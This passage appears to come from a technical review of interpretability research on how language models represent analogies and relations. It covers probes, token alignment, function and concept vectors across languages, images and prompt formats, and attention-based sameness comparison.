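A story analogy requires several relations to match together, whereas function vectors and four-term analogies concern one relation at a time. Lee and colleagues used 360 questions from the *StoryAnalogy* dataset (Cheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2023). One source story reads "Carbonic acid in rainwater breaks down rock. Plants grow in rock." The analogous target is "Salty ocean water erodes metal. Corals thrive on metal." A distractor describes roots and plant acids breaking up rock, so it shares the source's subject matter but not its structure.

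Each model chose between target and distractor twice, with the order reversed, and had to be right both times, so guessing would score 25%. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2-13B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B scored 42%, 61% and 55%.

Lee and colleagues then trained linear probes on the output of each attention head at the last token of a pair of stories, to distinguish source-target pairs from source-distractor pairs. In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy rose through the early layers and averaged 82.9% in layers 20 to 30. They conclude that the model represents analogical structure in a way that is linearly separable from lexical similarity.

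But in this dataset, the analogous stories also differ from the source in topic. Cheng and colleagues selected targets with similar relations but dissimilar entities, and distractors with nouns similar to the source's. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting that two stories are about different things. The original questions also included two randomly chosen stories, which Lee and colleagues dropped. Those random stories would make a useful control, because a probe that classified them as analogies would be detecting differences in topic.

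*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker results on a task where this shortcut is less useful. Probes had to rank stories by whether they illustrated the same proverb as a source story, and both the right and the wrong candidates included stories that superficially resembled the source. In Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the best probes reached a mean average precision of only about 0.35, where 1 means that all the analogous stories rank first. Accuracy was nearly flat across layers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 0.82 when prompted directly, so the task was solvable. The models and scoring differ from those of Lee and colleagues, but the contrast is a reason not to treat 82.9% as a general measure of how well models represent analogies.

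### Does token alignment amount to structure mapping?

The mutual alignment score measures how many tokens in two stories pair off as each other's closest match. Let $s_1, \dots, s_m$ be the vectors of the source's tokens at some layer, and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ those of the candidate's. Two tokens form a mutual match if each is more similar to the other, by cosine similarity, than to any other token in the other's story. The score is

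$$\mathrm{MAS} = \frac{\text{number of mutual matches}}{\min(m, n)}$$

Here is an invented case with three tokens in each story:

| | seawater | erodes | metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **rain** | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **dissolves** | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| **rock** | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

"Rain" and "seawater" are each other's best match, as are "dissolves" and "erodes". The best match for "rock" is "erodes", but "erodes" is closer to "dissolves", so "rock" remains unmatched and the score is 2/3.

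When the models chose correctly, the source aligned better with the target than with the distractor, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. When they chose incorrectly, the source aligned better with the distractor in most layers and only slightly better with the target in the middle ones. In one pair of stories, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". These matches resemble the aligned embeddings that Minegishi and colleagues found for counterparts in two domains, although these words come from ordinary stories.

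Lee and colleagues interpret the alignment as similar to human structure mapping. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) proposes that the rules for matching two domains depend on how a person's knowledge of them is structured, not on the domains' specific content. An analogy must match items one to one, and if two relations match, the items that fill their roles must match too. For example, if "dissolves" corresponds to "erodes", then what dissolves must correspond to what erodes.

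The alignment score requires one-to-one matches but doesn't directly measure whether the roles correspond. If the target were "metal erodes seawater", the same words could still pair off and give a score of 2/3, despite the reversed roles. The score might fall, though, because the vectors come from a model that has processed the whole sentence, so they may encode roles. Reversing the roles while keeping the same words would test this.

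Similar sentence structure could also raise the score. Cheng and colleagues had a language model write many of the targets to parallel their sources, often sentence by sentence, so even grammatical words and punctuation may have counterparts. Targets that follow the source especially closely might be both easier to align and easier to choose, in which case alignment would accompany success without causing it. The evidence so far supports only a correlation between alignment and success, because Lee and colleagues did not change the alignment to see whether the answer changed.

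*Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) runs causal tests on models that process images as well as text. It compares activations across layers and finds that matches between objects dominate in early layers and matches between relations in later ones. It then identifies individual heads that support each type of answer. Disabling the three strongest relational heads in Gemma-4-26B reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance. With the same heads disabled, accuracy returned to 100% when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, so the heads were necessary only for answering directly.

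## Transfer of function vectors across languages and from text to images

The antonym vector for "hot → cold, big → small" comes entirely from English word pairs, so it might encode little more than a tendency to produce certain English adjectives. Adding it to a French prompt tests this. If the model then turns "propre" (clean) into "sale" (dirty), the vector must encode more than associations with the English words it came from. Applying a vector from text to photographs is a harder test, because the examples are words and the query is an image.

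Successful transfer doesn't prove that the vector represents the relation. Like the vector for capital cities, it may work partly by favouring the right type of answer. Or the model may convert "propre" into much the same internal state as "clean" before the vector takes effect, in which case the vector would be acting on a familiar input even though the word is new.

A transfer score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. If a model answers 40% of French prompts correctly with a vector from English examples, the vector has transferred fully if one from French examples also gives 40%, but only partly if the French one gives 80%.

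### Is there a common state for a word and its translation?

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, looked for such a common state in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Each of their prompts contained five translated words and a sixth to translate. For instance, one prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and another for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last position from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. The output depended on the layer:

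- Up to layer 11, the model still gave the Chinese word for "lemon".
- From layer 12 to 16, it gave "limone", the Italian word for "lemon".
- From layer 17, it gave "libro", the Italian word for "book".

The output language therefore reaches the last position several layers before the word does. Dumas and colleagues suggest that a function vector may carry the language information. The middle stage was weaker in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, where the two steps probably overlap more. Dumas and colleagues also note that a study of factual recall found the opposite order.

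These results don't show whether the model represents "book" independently of language. It might instead hold a specifically German representation and convert that into Italian. To find out, Dumas and colleagues patched the position of the word itself, using the average of its states from five prompts with different input and output languages. Suppose that the state for a concept in language $i$ is the sum of a shared part $z_C$ and a language part $z_i$. Averaging over $k$ languages then gives

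$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(z_C + z_i) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i$$

Averaging a model's internal states over translation prompts in different languages preserves the concept but blurs the language-specific parts. The model translated the average better than a state from a single prompt, and so did five other models. Averaging over five prompts with the same pair of languages didn't help, so the improvement came from combining languages. If each language had its own separate representation of the concept, the model shouldn't have been able to translate the average.

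The average would also work if the states were only similar across languages, so they may still hold some language-specific content. The concepts were also simple and picturable, and such concepts usually have close equivalents in other languages. For words like these, though, the result makes it likely that a vector that works in a second language is acting on a state partly like those in the language it came from.

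### Changing the word, the language or the relation

Feucht and colleagues used translation prompts to distinguish concept induction heads, which copy word meanings, from function-vector heads. In Llama-2-7B, they took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about "child" and patched them into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt about another word. The model still answered in Chinese, but gave the word for "child". When they instead patched the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model kept the second prompt's word but gave it in English.

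The two results come from different sets of languages, so the contrast between them is less clear than it looks. Patching function-vector heads from the Spanish-to-Italian prompts into the Japanese-to-Chinese ones did not switch the output to Italian. Concept heads worked least well on the French, English, German and Russian set, where function-vector heads worked best. English may be an unusually easy language to switch to. The two types of head also overlap. In each of the two Llama models, the same head ranks first on both scores.

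The task in these prompts is translation into a particular language. Whether languages share a relation such as oppositeness is more relevant to analogy. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied this in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They split the model's activity into features, which are units learned by a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers. Each feature tends to respond to something recognisable, such as a request for an antonym.

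The researchers identified features for the operation (finding the opposite), the operand ("small") and the language. They then suppressed one group at a time and activated a substitute:

| What they replaced | Substitute | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Features for synonyms | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Features for "hot" | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
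| Language | Features for another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The synonym and "hot" features came from English prompts but worked in all three languages. The synonym features determined the answer at about four times their natural strength whether the prompt was in English, French or Chinese, so they seem to have worked about as well in the other two languages as in English. However, they needed to be this strong even in English, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of what represents the relation.

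English still had a special status, because the shared features for "large" had stronger direct effects on the English word than on its translations. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that shared representations form even in models trained without English or any other dominant language, so models do not necessarily translate everything into English first.

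The antonym experiment is strong evidence that models can represent a relation separately from the language of the words it links. But the prompts named the relation, so the model didn't have to infer it from examples. The explanation is also incomplete because the antonym features seem to act partly by changing where attention heads attend, which the method could not trace.

### Function vectors taken from one language

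Two studies from 2026 tested function vectors across languages. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors from example pairs of English words and their French, German or Spanish translations, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They added each vector to prompts with no examples, then checked how highly the model ranked the correct translation in ten languages.

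On average, the correct translation moved up the ranking in all ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. For "wallet", the tokens that gained the most probability in Gemma 2 included the Chinese and Portuguese words for it. Depending on the model, six to eight of the top ten heads were the same for every translation direction. Removing the vector's direction from the residual stream made translations worse in other languages too, but changed accuracy on general benchmarks by at most 1 to 2 percentage points.

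A vector that encoded "give this meaning in a language other than English" could have these effects, whereas a mapping from English into French alone would not. But the measure is lenient. As Laiyk and colleagues point out, a token that rises from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 counts as a large improvement, although the model still wouldn't produce it. Gains are also hard to compare between languages, because the correct words in languages such as Arabic and Hindi started much lower and had more room to rise.

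Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models*, compare transfer across languages directly with performance in the same language. The model had to identify which of six emotions a sentence expresses. They built each vector from prompts with five examples and added it to prompts with instructions but no examples. The table gives macro-F1 scores for Qwen3-8B on a scale from 0 to 100. Macro-F1 penalises both missed emotions and false alarms.

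| Language of the sentence | No vector | Vector from the same language | Vectors from the other four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 36.4 | 53.7 | 50.5–54.4 |
| German | 16.9 | 41.9 | 41.3–44.1 |
| Chinese | 18.4 | 43.5 | 43.3–44.2 |
| Spanish | 41.4 | 62.8 | 60.3–62.4 |
| Russian | 52.5 | 74.5 | 70.7–72.4 |

Transfer here is nearly complete, and for English, German and Chinese the best vector came from another language. Even an arbitrary disturbance to a model can improve its score. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), which used vectors for languages rather than tasks, random vectors raised the average score by 1.4 points. The gains in the table are far too large to be explained this way.

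These gains could still come mostly from favouring the right type of answer. The six possible emotions are the same in every language, and Xue and colleagues scored only the first token of the answer, so a model that began its reply differently would have lost credit. They also tried prompts that listed colours and nations alongside the emotions. With these prompts, the score for English sentences was 0.6 without a vector and 48.6 with the English one. The vector evidently makes the model choose emotions rather than colours, but the model may already be able to recognise anger in a sentence without it.

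### Text examples applied to images

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, gave three such models of 7 to 8 billion parameters text examples such as "Greece : Athens". They saved the task vector at the last colon, then patched it into a prompt that contained only an image, such as a flag, for which the right answer was the country's capital. In the other tasks, the right answer was a country's currency, an animal's Latin name, the term for its young, or the colour or flavour of a food.

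They tested every combination of text and images, except that LLaVA-v1.5 can't learn from image examples. The figures are average accuracies over the six tasks:

| Source of the vector | Query | Idefics2 | Mantis-Fuyu | LLaVA-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Text | 65% | 34% | 59% |
| Text | Image | 51% | 31% | 32% |
| Image | Image | 31% | 20% | – |
| Image | Text | 42% | 25% | – |

Vectors from text did better on image queries than vectors from images. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples are noisier because the model must first recognise what each picture shows. Image vectors transferred only partially to text queries, scoring 23 percentage points below text vectors in Idefics2 and 9 points below in Mantis-Fuyu.

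Text vectors also lost accuracy when the query changed from text to an image, most of all in LLaVA. Some of this loss may be due to the model failing to recognise the flag or the animal rather than to the vector. But in LLaVA, the text vectors for animal young and food flavours did no better on images than always giving the most common answer (18% and 31%), so those two tasks provide no evidence of transfer.

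When the text examples were left in the prompt before the image, accuracy was only 9 to 18%, and the models often described the picture instead of following the pattern. Patching therefore shows that a model can apply a text-derived task to an image, but it doesn't show that the model normally does so. In Idefics2, patching in the text vector also gave higher accuracy than ordinary prompting with image examples (51% versus 43%). That advantage comes entirely from the animal-young task, where the scores were 62% and 12%, and the two methods are about equal over the other five tasks.

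LLaVA and Idefics2 were built by adding vision to an existing language model. Luo and colleagues took task vectors from those original language models, which had never processed an image, and applied them to image queries. These vectors worked slightly better than the vision-language models' own (37% compared with 32% for LLaVA, and 52% compared with 51% for Idefics2). They can't contain anything specifically visual, so the vision-language model must have turned the flag into a state that the language model's existing mechanisms could use, much as Llama 2 seems to do with words from different languages.

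Vectors could also be extracted from a written instruction, such as "The capital city of the country:", and in Idefics2 these worked about as well as vectors from five examples. The task vector therefore does not depend on one way of specifying the task, although Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors in text-only models can fail when the question format changes.

### Relations between objects in a picture

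Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, studied relations that a model has to find in a picture, such as which object is above the lamp, rather than facts it can recall, such as the capital of a country. They used OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL, each with about 4 billion parameters. Each prompt had four example images of the same relation, such as one object above another, and each image came with the names of the two objects. The model then saw a new image and the name of one object, and had to name the object in that relation to it.

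They built a function vector for each relation from ten attention heads. To find the heads, they used corrupted prompts in which each of the four examples showed a different relation. They then added the vectors to prompts with no examples. On artificial images of ten objects that hadn't appeared during extraction, the results were:

| | OpenFlamingo | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Four examples in the prompt | 9.4% | 21.3% |
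| Extracted vector | 11% | 23.3% |
| Fine-tuned vector | 13.6% | 72.2% |

Each image contained five objects besides the one in the question, so a random guess among them would be right 20% of the time. The extracted vectors therefore provide little evidence that either model had worked out the relation. Fu and colleagues obtained the impressive 72.2% by training the vectors on 1,000 further images while leaving the model's weights unchanged. This result shows that Qwen3-VL can find the right object for unfamiliar items when given a suitable vector, but not that it forms such a vector from examples.

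Fu and colleagues also combined vectors to solve analogies with diagonal relations, such as "above left". From one source image with objects $x_1$ and $y_1$, they gave each basic relation $t$ a weight according to how well its vector $v_t$ predicted $y_1$:

$$w_t = \frac{P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_t)}{\sum_{t'} P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_{t'})}, \qquad v_{\text{composite}} = \sum_t w_t v_t$$

If the vectors for "above" and "left" each gave the correct object a probability of 0.30, and those for "below" and "right" each gave it 0.05, the weights would be about 0.43 for each of the first two and 0.07 for each of the others. With the composite vector added, Qwen3-VL reached 45.1% accuracy on new images, compared with 28.7% with four ordinary examples. OpenFlamingo reached 16.8% and 8.1%, respectively. The vectors can evidently be combined usefully, but the researchers used a formula to infer the relation from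 the source pair rather than having the model infer it.

In OpenFlamingo, vectors from the artificial images also worked about as well on photographs as vectors extracted from photographs. But OpenFlamingo's vectors for "above", "below", "left" and "right" are nearly identical, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.96, so they may mostly carry an instruction to name another object in the picture rather than the specific spatial relation. Qwen3-VL's vectors are much more distinct, with similarities between −0.02 and 0.56, so repeating the photograph test in that model would be more informative.

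## Changes of prompt format: function vectors and concept vectors

Translating an antonym prompt into French replaces its words but leaves the model's job the same, which is to write a word with the opposite meaning. A multiple-choice question changes the job as well:

> unveil → ? (a) optional (b) mild (c) con (d) conceal

"Unveil" and "conceal" are still opposites, but the model must now answer "d". Opiełka and colleagues found that the function vector from questions like this one is almost entirely different from the one from "hot → cold, big → small", so function vectors don't represent only the relation.

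The experiment used the 1,050 prompts mentioned earlier, 50 for each combination of relation and format. The relations were antonyms, synonyms, plurals, translations, past tenses, categories (apple → fruit) and causes (rain → wet). The open-ended prompts, in English or French, had five examples each, and the multiple-choice prompts had three. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion).

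### Two ways to choose the heads

Function vectors and concept vectors are both sums of attention-head outputs at the last position of a prompt, but they differ in which heads they include. To choose heads for function vectors, Opiełka and colleagues ranked them by average indirect effect, as Todd and colleagues had done, but they averaged the effect over all the prompt formats.

For concept vectors, they ranked heads by their RSA scores. The score is the rank correlation between $S_{\ell j}$, the similarities between a head's outputs on each pair of prompts, and $C$, which marks the pairs that share a relation:

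$$\mathrm{RSA}(a_{\ell j}) = \rho\big(S_{\ell j},\, C\big)$$

Both kinds of head lie at similar depths in the network, but in each of the four models, no head ranks in the top five by both measures.

This result is not very surprising, because two unrelated rankings of a thousand heads would also seldom share a member in their top fives. Further down the rankings, the overlap is greater than chance would predict. In the smaller Llama, the two top-100 lists share 28 heads, whereas two random sets of 100 from its 1,024 heads would share about 10. The two properties are therefore related across the network, but the heads with the strongest causal effects are not the ones that group prompts most consistently by relation.

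### What near-orthogonality leaves open

In the larger Llama, function vectors for the same relation are nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts (cosine similarity close to zero). Within a question type, their similarity averages 0.90, so their content depends mostly on question type. Concept vectors group mainly by relation and more weakly by question type (0.55), partly because Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for this property.

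Opiełka and colleagues found that the multiple-choice function vectors still clustered together when the model had to write out the chosen word instead of a letter, so letter answers are not the only reason that function vectors differ between formats. They also isolated three heads that ranked among the top ten by causal effect in all three formats. Among multiple-choice prompts, the outputs of these heads grouped by relation, but for any one relation they were nearly orthogonal to the same heads' outputs on open-ended prompts.

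Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format". However, a low cosine similarity doesn't rule out a common component. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a relation part $r$, which is the same in both formats, and a format part $f$, and that the parts are all at right angles to each other. If the two format parts are equally long, the similarity between the vectors is

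$$\cos = \frac{\lVert r \rVert^2}{\lVert r \rVert^2 + \lVert f \rVert^2}$$

When $f$ is three times as long as $r$, this is only 0.1, even though both vectors contain exactly the same $r$.

Patching across formats suggests there may be such a component. Opiełka and colleagues averaged a head's output over intact multiple-choice prompts and inserted the average into corrupted open-ended English prompts. The best head raised the probability of the right word by 0.23, compared with 0.41 when the output came from French prompts. Some of the effect may come from replacing the misleading output that the corrupted examples produced. Inserting multiple-choice outputs for a different relation would show how much.

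In each of the six combinations of source and target, one to four of the five strongest heads were also in the original top five for function vectors, and none was in the top five for concept vectors. The format of the patched prompts therefore doesn't explain why patching misses the concept-vector heads. The evidence is weak for multiple-choice targets, because no head raised the probability of the right answer by more than 0.02 in those cases.

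The similarity between two vectors can also be a poor predictor of their effects. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) extracted vectors for 12 tasks, using eight differently worded templates for each, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, an antonym vector reached 74% accuracy both on its own template and on the others. Across six models, adding the cosine similarity between two templates' vectors to a prediction of transfer based on the task explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variance. The study doesn't contradict the failure on multiple choice, because its templates were all open-ended and usually named the task, and its vectors came from the whole residual stream. It supports the view that function vectors transfer well between prompts that ask for the same kind of answer.

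### Steering "salty" towards "sweet"

Opiełka and colleagues built ambiguous prompts to compare the effects of the two kinds of vector. Each prompt has three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, then two English words with their French translations, and then a new English word. Without intervention, the models tend to translate the new word. The researchers add a vector, multiplied by a constant, to the residual stream at the last position and measure how much the probability of the antonym rises.

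After "salty", Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters gives a 49% probability to the beginning of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the tokens that gained most from each antonym vector, in percentage points:

| Prompts the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | sweet +56, fresh +16, bland +6 | sweet +49, fresh +8, bland +3 |
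| Open-ended French | su +31, dou +27, frais +5 | sweet +54, fresh +9, bland +3 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, A +1 | sweet +35, fresh +12, bland +4 |

"Su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which can both mean "sweet". So the French function vector conveyed oppositeness, but it also made the model answer in French. The multiple-choice function vector mostly conveyed that an answer begins with a bracket. All three concept vectors led to "sweet".

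The language signal seems to be fairly general. In the two larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the answer towards the French translation almost as strongly as those from French prompts did. French was the only foreign language in the ambiguous prompts, so a vector that encoded "answer in another language" could have had this effect.

Concept vectors from English antonym examples also strengthened the antonym relation in Spanish. Opiełka and colleagues wrote the ambiguous prompts in Spanish, with translation into English as the competing task. The vectors favoured the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive), so the language of the answer came from the prompt.

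Consistency was measured over many prompts by comparing the model's full output probabilities after steering with vectors from different formats. Concept vectors gave more similar outputs than function vectors in all four models. But this measure favours weak vectors, since two vectors that did nothing would give identical probabilities. The "salty" case is more convincing because the concept vectors changed the answer substantially.

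### Why concept vectors are weaker

Function vectors usually raise the right answer's probability more than concept vectors do when the vector comes from the same format as the steered prompt. When the prompt contains no examples, concept vectors have almost no effect. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), the preprint of this study, reports 58% for function vectors and 2% for concept vectors on such prompts in the larger Llama. That comparison was uneven, since the function vector used 100 heads and the concept vector used three, but the final paper used equal numbers and still found that concept vectors had a minimal effect.

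The weakness is partly due to how the heads were chosen. A head can have a high RSA score even if no later layer uses its output. An output that is the same in every format also contains no information about whether the answer should be "sweet", "sucré" or a letter. Function vectors contain that information, which improves the model's answers when the format matches and worsens them when it doesn't.

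Opiełka and colleagues propose that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt has already introduced. In the ambiguous prompts, the three antonym pairs introduce the relation, and the concept vector makes the model favor it. The prompt "salty →" alone introduces no relation for the vector to strengthen. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not identify the signal that the vector is supposed to strengthen. The steering also worked best when they multiplied the vectors by 10 or 15, so it may not reflect what these heads do at their normal strength.

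The preprint reached a more pessimistic conclusion about multiple choice than the final version. It covered only the two Llama models and three verbal relations, and its concept vectors from multiple-choice prompts barely raised the antonym's probability. The final version changed the ambiguous prompts, the number of heads and the choice of layer, so it isn't clear which change led to the different result.

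The preprint also tested "previous" and "next", which the final paper leaves out. Some prompts used familiar lists (Monday → Tuesday), and others asked for the item before or after an asterisk in a row of letters or words. The highest score any head got for grouping these prompts by relation was 0.16, versus 0.75 for the verbal relations. The larger Llama still answered 98% of the list questions and 62% of the others correctly. The preprint takes this as a sign that the model lacks abstract concepts of "previous" and "next". But recalling the day after Monday and picking out the item beside a mark may be different operations, in which case a model could do both well without a shared representation.

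### Detection and execution, or a backup circuit

Patching doesn't find concept-vector heads, even though they represent relations so consistently. Opiełka and colleagues offer two possible explanations. These heads may detect the relation, and function-vector heads then apply it. Or they may belong to a separate, partly redundant circuit that does little while the main circuit is working.

The preprint favoured detection, because concept vectors sometimes represented the right relation when the model gave the wrong answer. But a backup circuit could also represent the right relation in those cases, if the model wasn't using it. The failure of patching doesn't settle the question either, because patching restores one head at a time and can miss both detectors that work only in combination and unused backup circuits.

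Two experiments would help to separate the explanations. Researchers could add a concept vector while holding the outputs of the function-vector heads fixed. If the steering effect disappeared, the concept vector must work through those heads. They could also ablate the concept-vector heads, both in an intact model and in one without its function-vector heads. If the concept-vector heads are a backup, ablating them should matter mainly in the model without function-vector heads. If they are detectors, ablating them should harm the intact model and change what its function-vector heads write.

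Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, ran part of the second experiment in 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The task was to continue patterns of words such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. They removed heads in order of their score and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing equally many random heads:

| Heads removed | Largest extra loss | Share of heads removed at that point |
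|---|---|---|
| Ranked by causal effect | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Ranked by RSA | 20.7 points | 19.5% |

Removing heads ranked by RSA did more damage than random removal in all 17 models, which suggests that these heads aren't a backup that is idle in an intact model. But 19.5% of the larger Llama's heads is about 1,000, and a set that large probably includes many heads with a causal role of their own. The random sets also came from different layers, and the researchers silenced the heads at every position in the prompt, not only the last. They didn't test whether the function-vector heads' outputs changed, a change that the detection hypothesis requires.

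### Instructions and examples

A prompt can also convey a task without examples, as in "Map a country to its capital city". In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues extended function vectors to such instructions, using 50 tasks. A larger model wrote the instructions, and the researchers kept the five that worked best for each task. To corrupt the prompts, they replaced the instruction with an equally probable string of tokens, a passage of ordinary text or an instruction for another task. They then scored the heads by patching, as before.

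The resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples shared only seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and four in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. The overlap expected by chance in the 8-billion-parameter models is less than one head, so the mechanisms overlap, but most of the strongest heads differ.

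Adding both vectors generally worked better than adding either alone, possibly because they carry different information. But adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models, so part of the gain came from the stronger intervention.

Davidson and colleagues also built vectors from heads chosen with one kind of prompt and activations recorded on the other. Heads chosen with instructions usually still made a fairly good vector when their outputs came from examples. Heads chosen with examples lost more accuracy when their outputs came from instructions. Models thus seem to follow instructions using heads that also play a minor part in learning from examples, whereas the main heads for examples seem less useful for instructions. Instruction vectors were also much more effective in models further trained to follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that another method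 might find a common representation that theirs missed.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, applied the logit lens to individual heads and found some whose outputs decode to words describing the task. These "lexical task heads" are a candidate for a mechanism shared across prompt formats. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, one head's output decodes to "opposite" and "reverse" both for "The antonym of push is" and for a list of antonym pairs. On average, 73% of the lexical task heads were the same for instructions and examples, and they were largely distinct from the function-vector heads.

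The criterion was generous, since a head qualified if one of its top ten tokens fitted the task in at least 10% of prompts. Patching provides better evidence. Inserting these heads' average outputs into bare queries had similar effects whether the averages came from instructions or examples, while outputs from a related task did not help in the same way. Patching recovered between about 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task. Strengthening these heads in prompts that the model had got wrong increased the number of answer-producing heads that promoted the correct answer.

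This is close to the sequence the detection hypothesis proposes, in which one group of heads represents the task and another produces the answer. But the researchers chose lexical task heads because their outputs decode to suitable words, not because those outputs stay similar across formats. Nobody has yet established whether lexical task heads are the same heads that make up concept vectors.

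## Same, different and equal: how networks compute sameness

Sameness is the simplest abstract relation because a model can check whether any two items match without having learned anything about them. By contrast, a model must have learned something about both "dirty" and "clean" to recognize that they are opposites. Identity rules such as ABA depend on sameness.

A network can easily learn to get every training example right without learning sameness. If the training data are four pairs, AA and BB (same) and AB and BA (different), a network that memorises the four answers makes no errors but has no basis for judging CC or CD. Adding more pairs may not help, because a large network can memorise those too. Researchers therefore test with symbols that never appeared in training, rather than with new pairs of familiar ones.

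### How attention can compare two tokens

An attention head can compare tokens through its queries and keys. Let $x$ be the vector of the current token and $y$ the vector of an earlier one. Leaving out the scaling constant, the head's score for the earlier token is

$$q \cdot k = (W_Q x)\cdot(W_K y) = x^{\top} M y, \qquad M = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

If $M$ is a positive multiple of the identity matrix $I$, the score is proportional to $x \cdot y$. Among vectors of equal length, this is highest when the two are the same. For example, suppose the token vectors are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), with $M = 10I$. When the current token is C, an earlier C scores 10, an earlier B scores 8 and an earlier A scores 6. After the softmax, the earlier C receives about 87% of the attention. The head measures similarity rather than exact sameness, so tokens with very similar vectors are harder to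 tell apart.

Whether this works for a token absent from training depends on the vectors. Suppose each token has its own dimension, so that A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1), and training includes only A and B. If $M$ has 1, 1, 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, it gives AA and BB a score of 1 and AB a score of 0, which is perfect on the training data, but it also gives CC a score of 0, as if the two tokens differed. With the two-dimensional vectors above, scores of 1 for AA and BB and 0 for AB and BA determine all four entries of $M$, which must be the identity, so the head also handles C correctly. For the comparison to generalise, $M$ has to act like a multiple of the identity in every direction that new tokens use.

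In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why training might produce such a matrix. In many artificial tasks, one can rename all the tokens consistently without changing how likely any training example is, so no token has a special role. For a broad class of these tasks, they prove that if a transformer's weights start in a certain small family, the weights stay in it throughout training. Within this family, a first-layer head can compare the tokens themselves only by identity or by matching each token with a fixed partner that the model has learned. The proof doesn't show that training from an ordinary random start leads to this family, although their experiments suggest that it does. Natural language also lacks this symmetry, since words are not interchangeable.

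Induction heads use this kind of equality test when they match "lamp" with "preceded by lamp". Yang and colleagues propose that symbol abstraction heads also use one to assign the roles A and B.

### A theorem about unseen symbols

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) studies which networks can learn such comparisons from examples. In its template tasks, each template is a labelled string with placeholders. For same-different judgments, the templates are $\alpha\alpha$, labelled +1, and $\alpha\beta$, labelled −1. A training example is a template with each placeholder replaced by a different token. In other tasks, the network must distinguish ABA from ABB, or work out what a short program prints when the variable names are new.

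They prove that a sufficiently wide transformer with one layer can learn any such task with numerical labels, provided that no string fits two templates. For any string $x$ that fits template $z$, even one made of unseen tokens, the error satisfies

$$|\hat{f}(x) - f_*(z)| \le C\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

The chance that this bound fails is at most $\delta + e^{-cn}$. Here $\hat{f}(x)$ is the network's output, $f_*(z)$ is the correct label, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $C$ and $c$ are constants that depend on the task and the network's settings. The diversity $\rho$ is high when no single token fills the placeholders too often. If the most common token appears in 1% of a template's examples, $\rho$ is 100. Quadrupling both $n$ and $\rho$ halves the bound, but adding examples with the same few tokens reduces only the first term.

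The transformer can succeed because attention has access to a table of which positions match. For AA and AB, the tables are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

CC has the same table as AA, and CD has the same table as AB. In the proof, only the final layer is trained, and the attention weights keep their random starting values. So random attention heads already carry enough information about matches for a trained final layer to use. The theorem doesn't show that a head learns to compare tokens. In experiments, however, training all the layers took less data.

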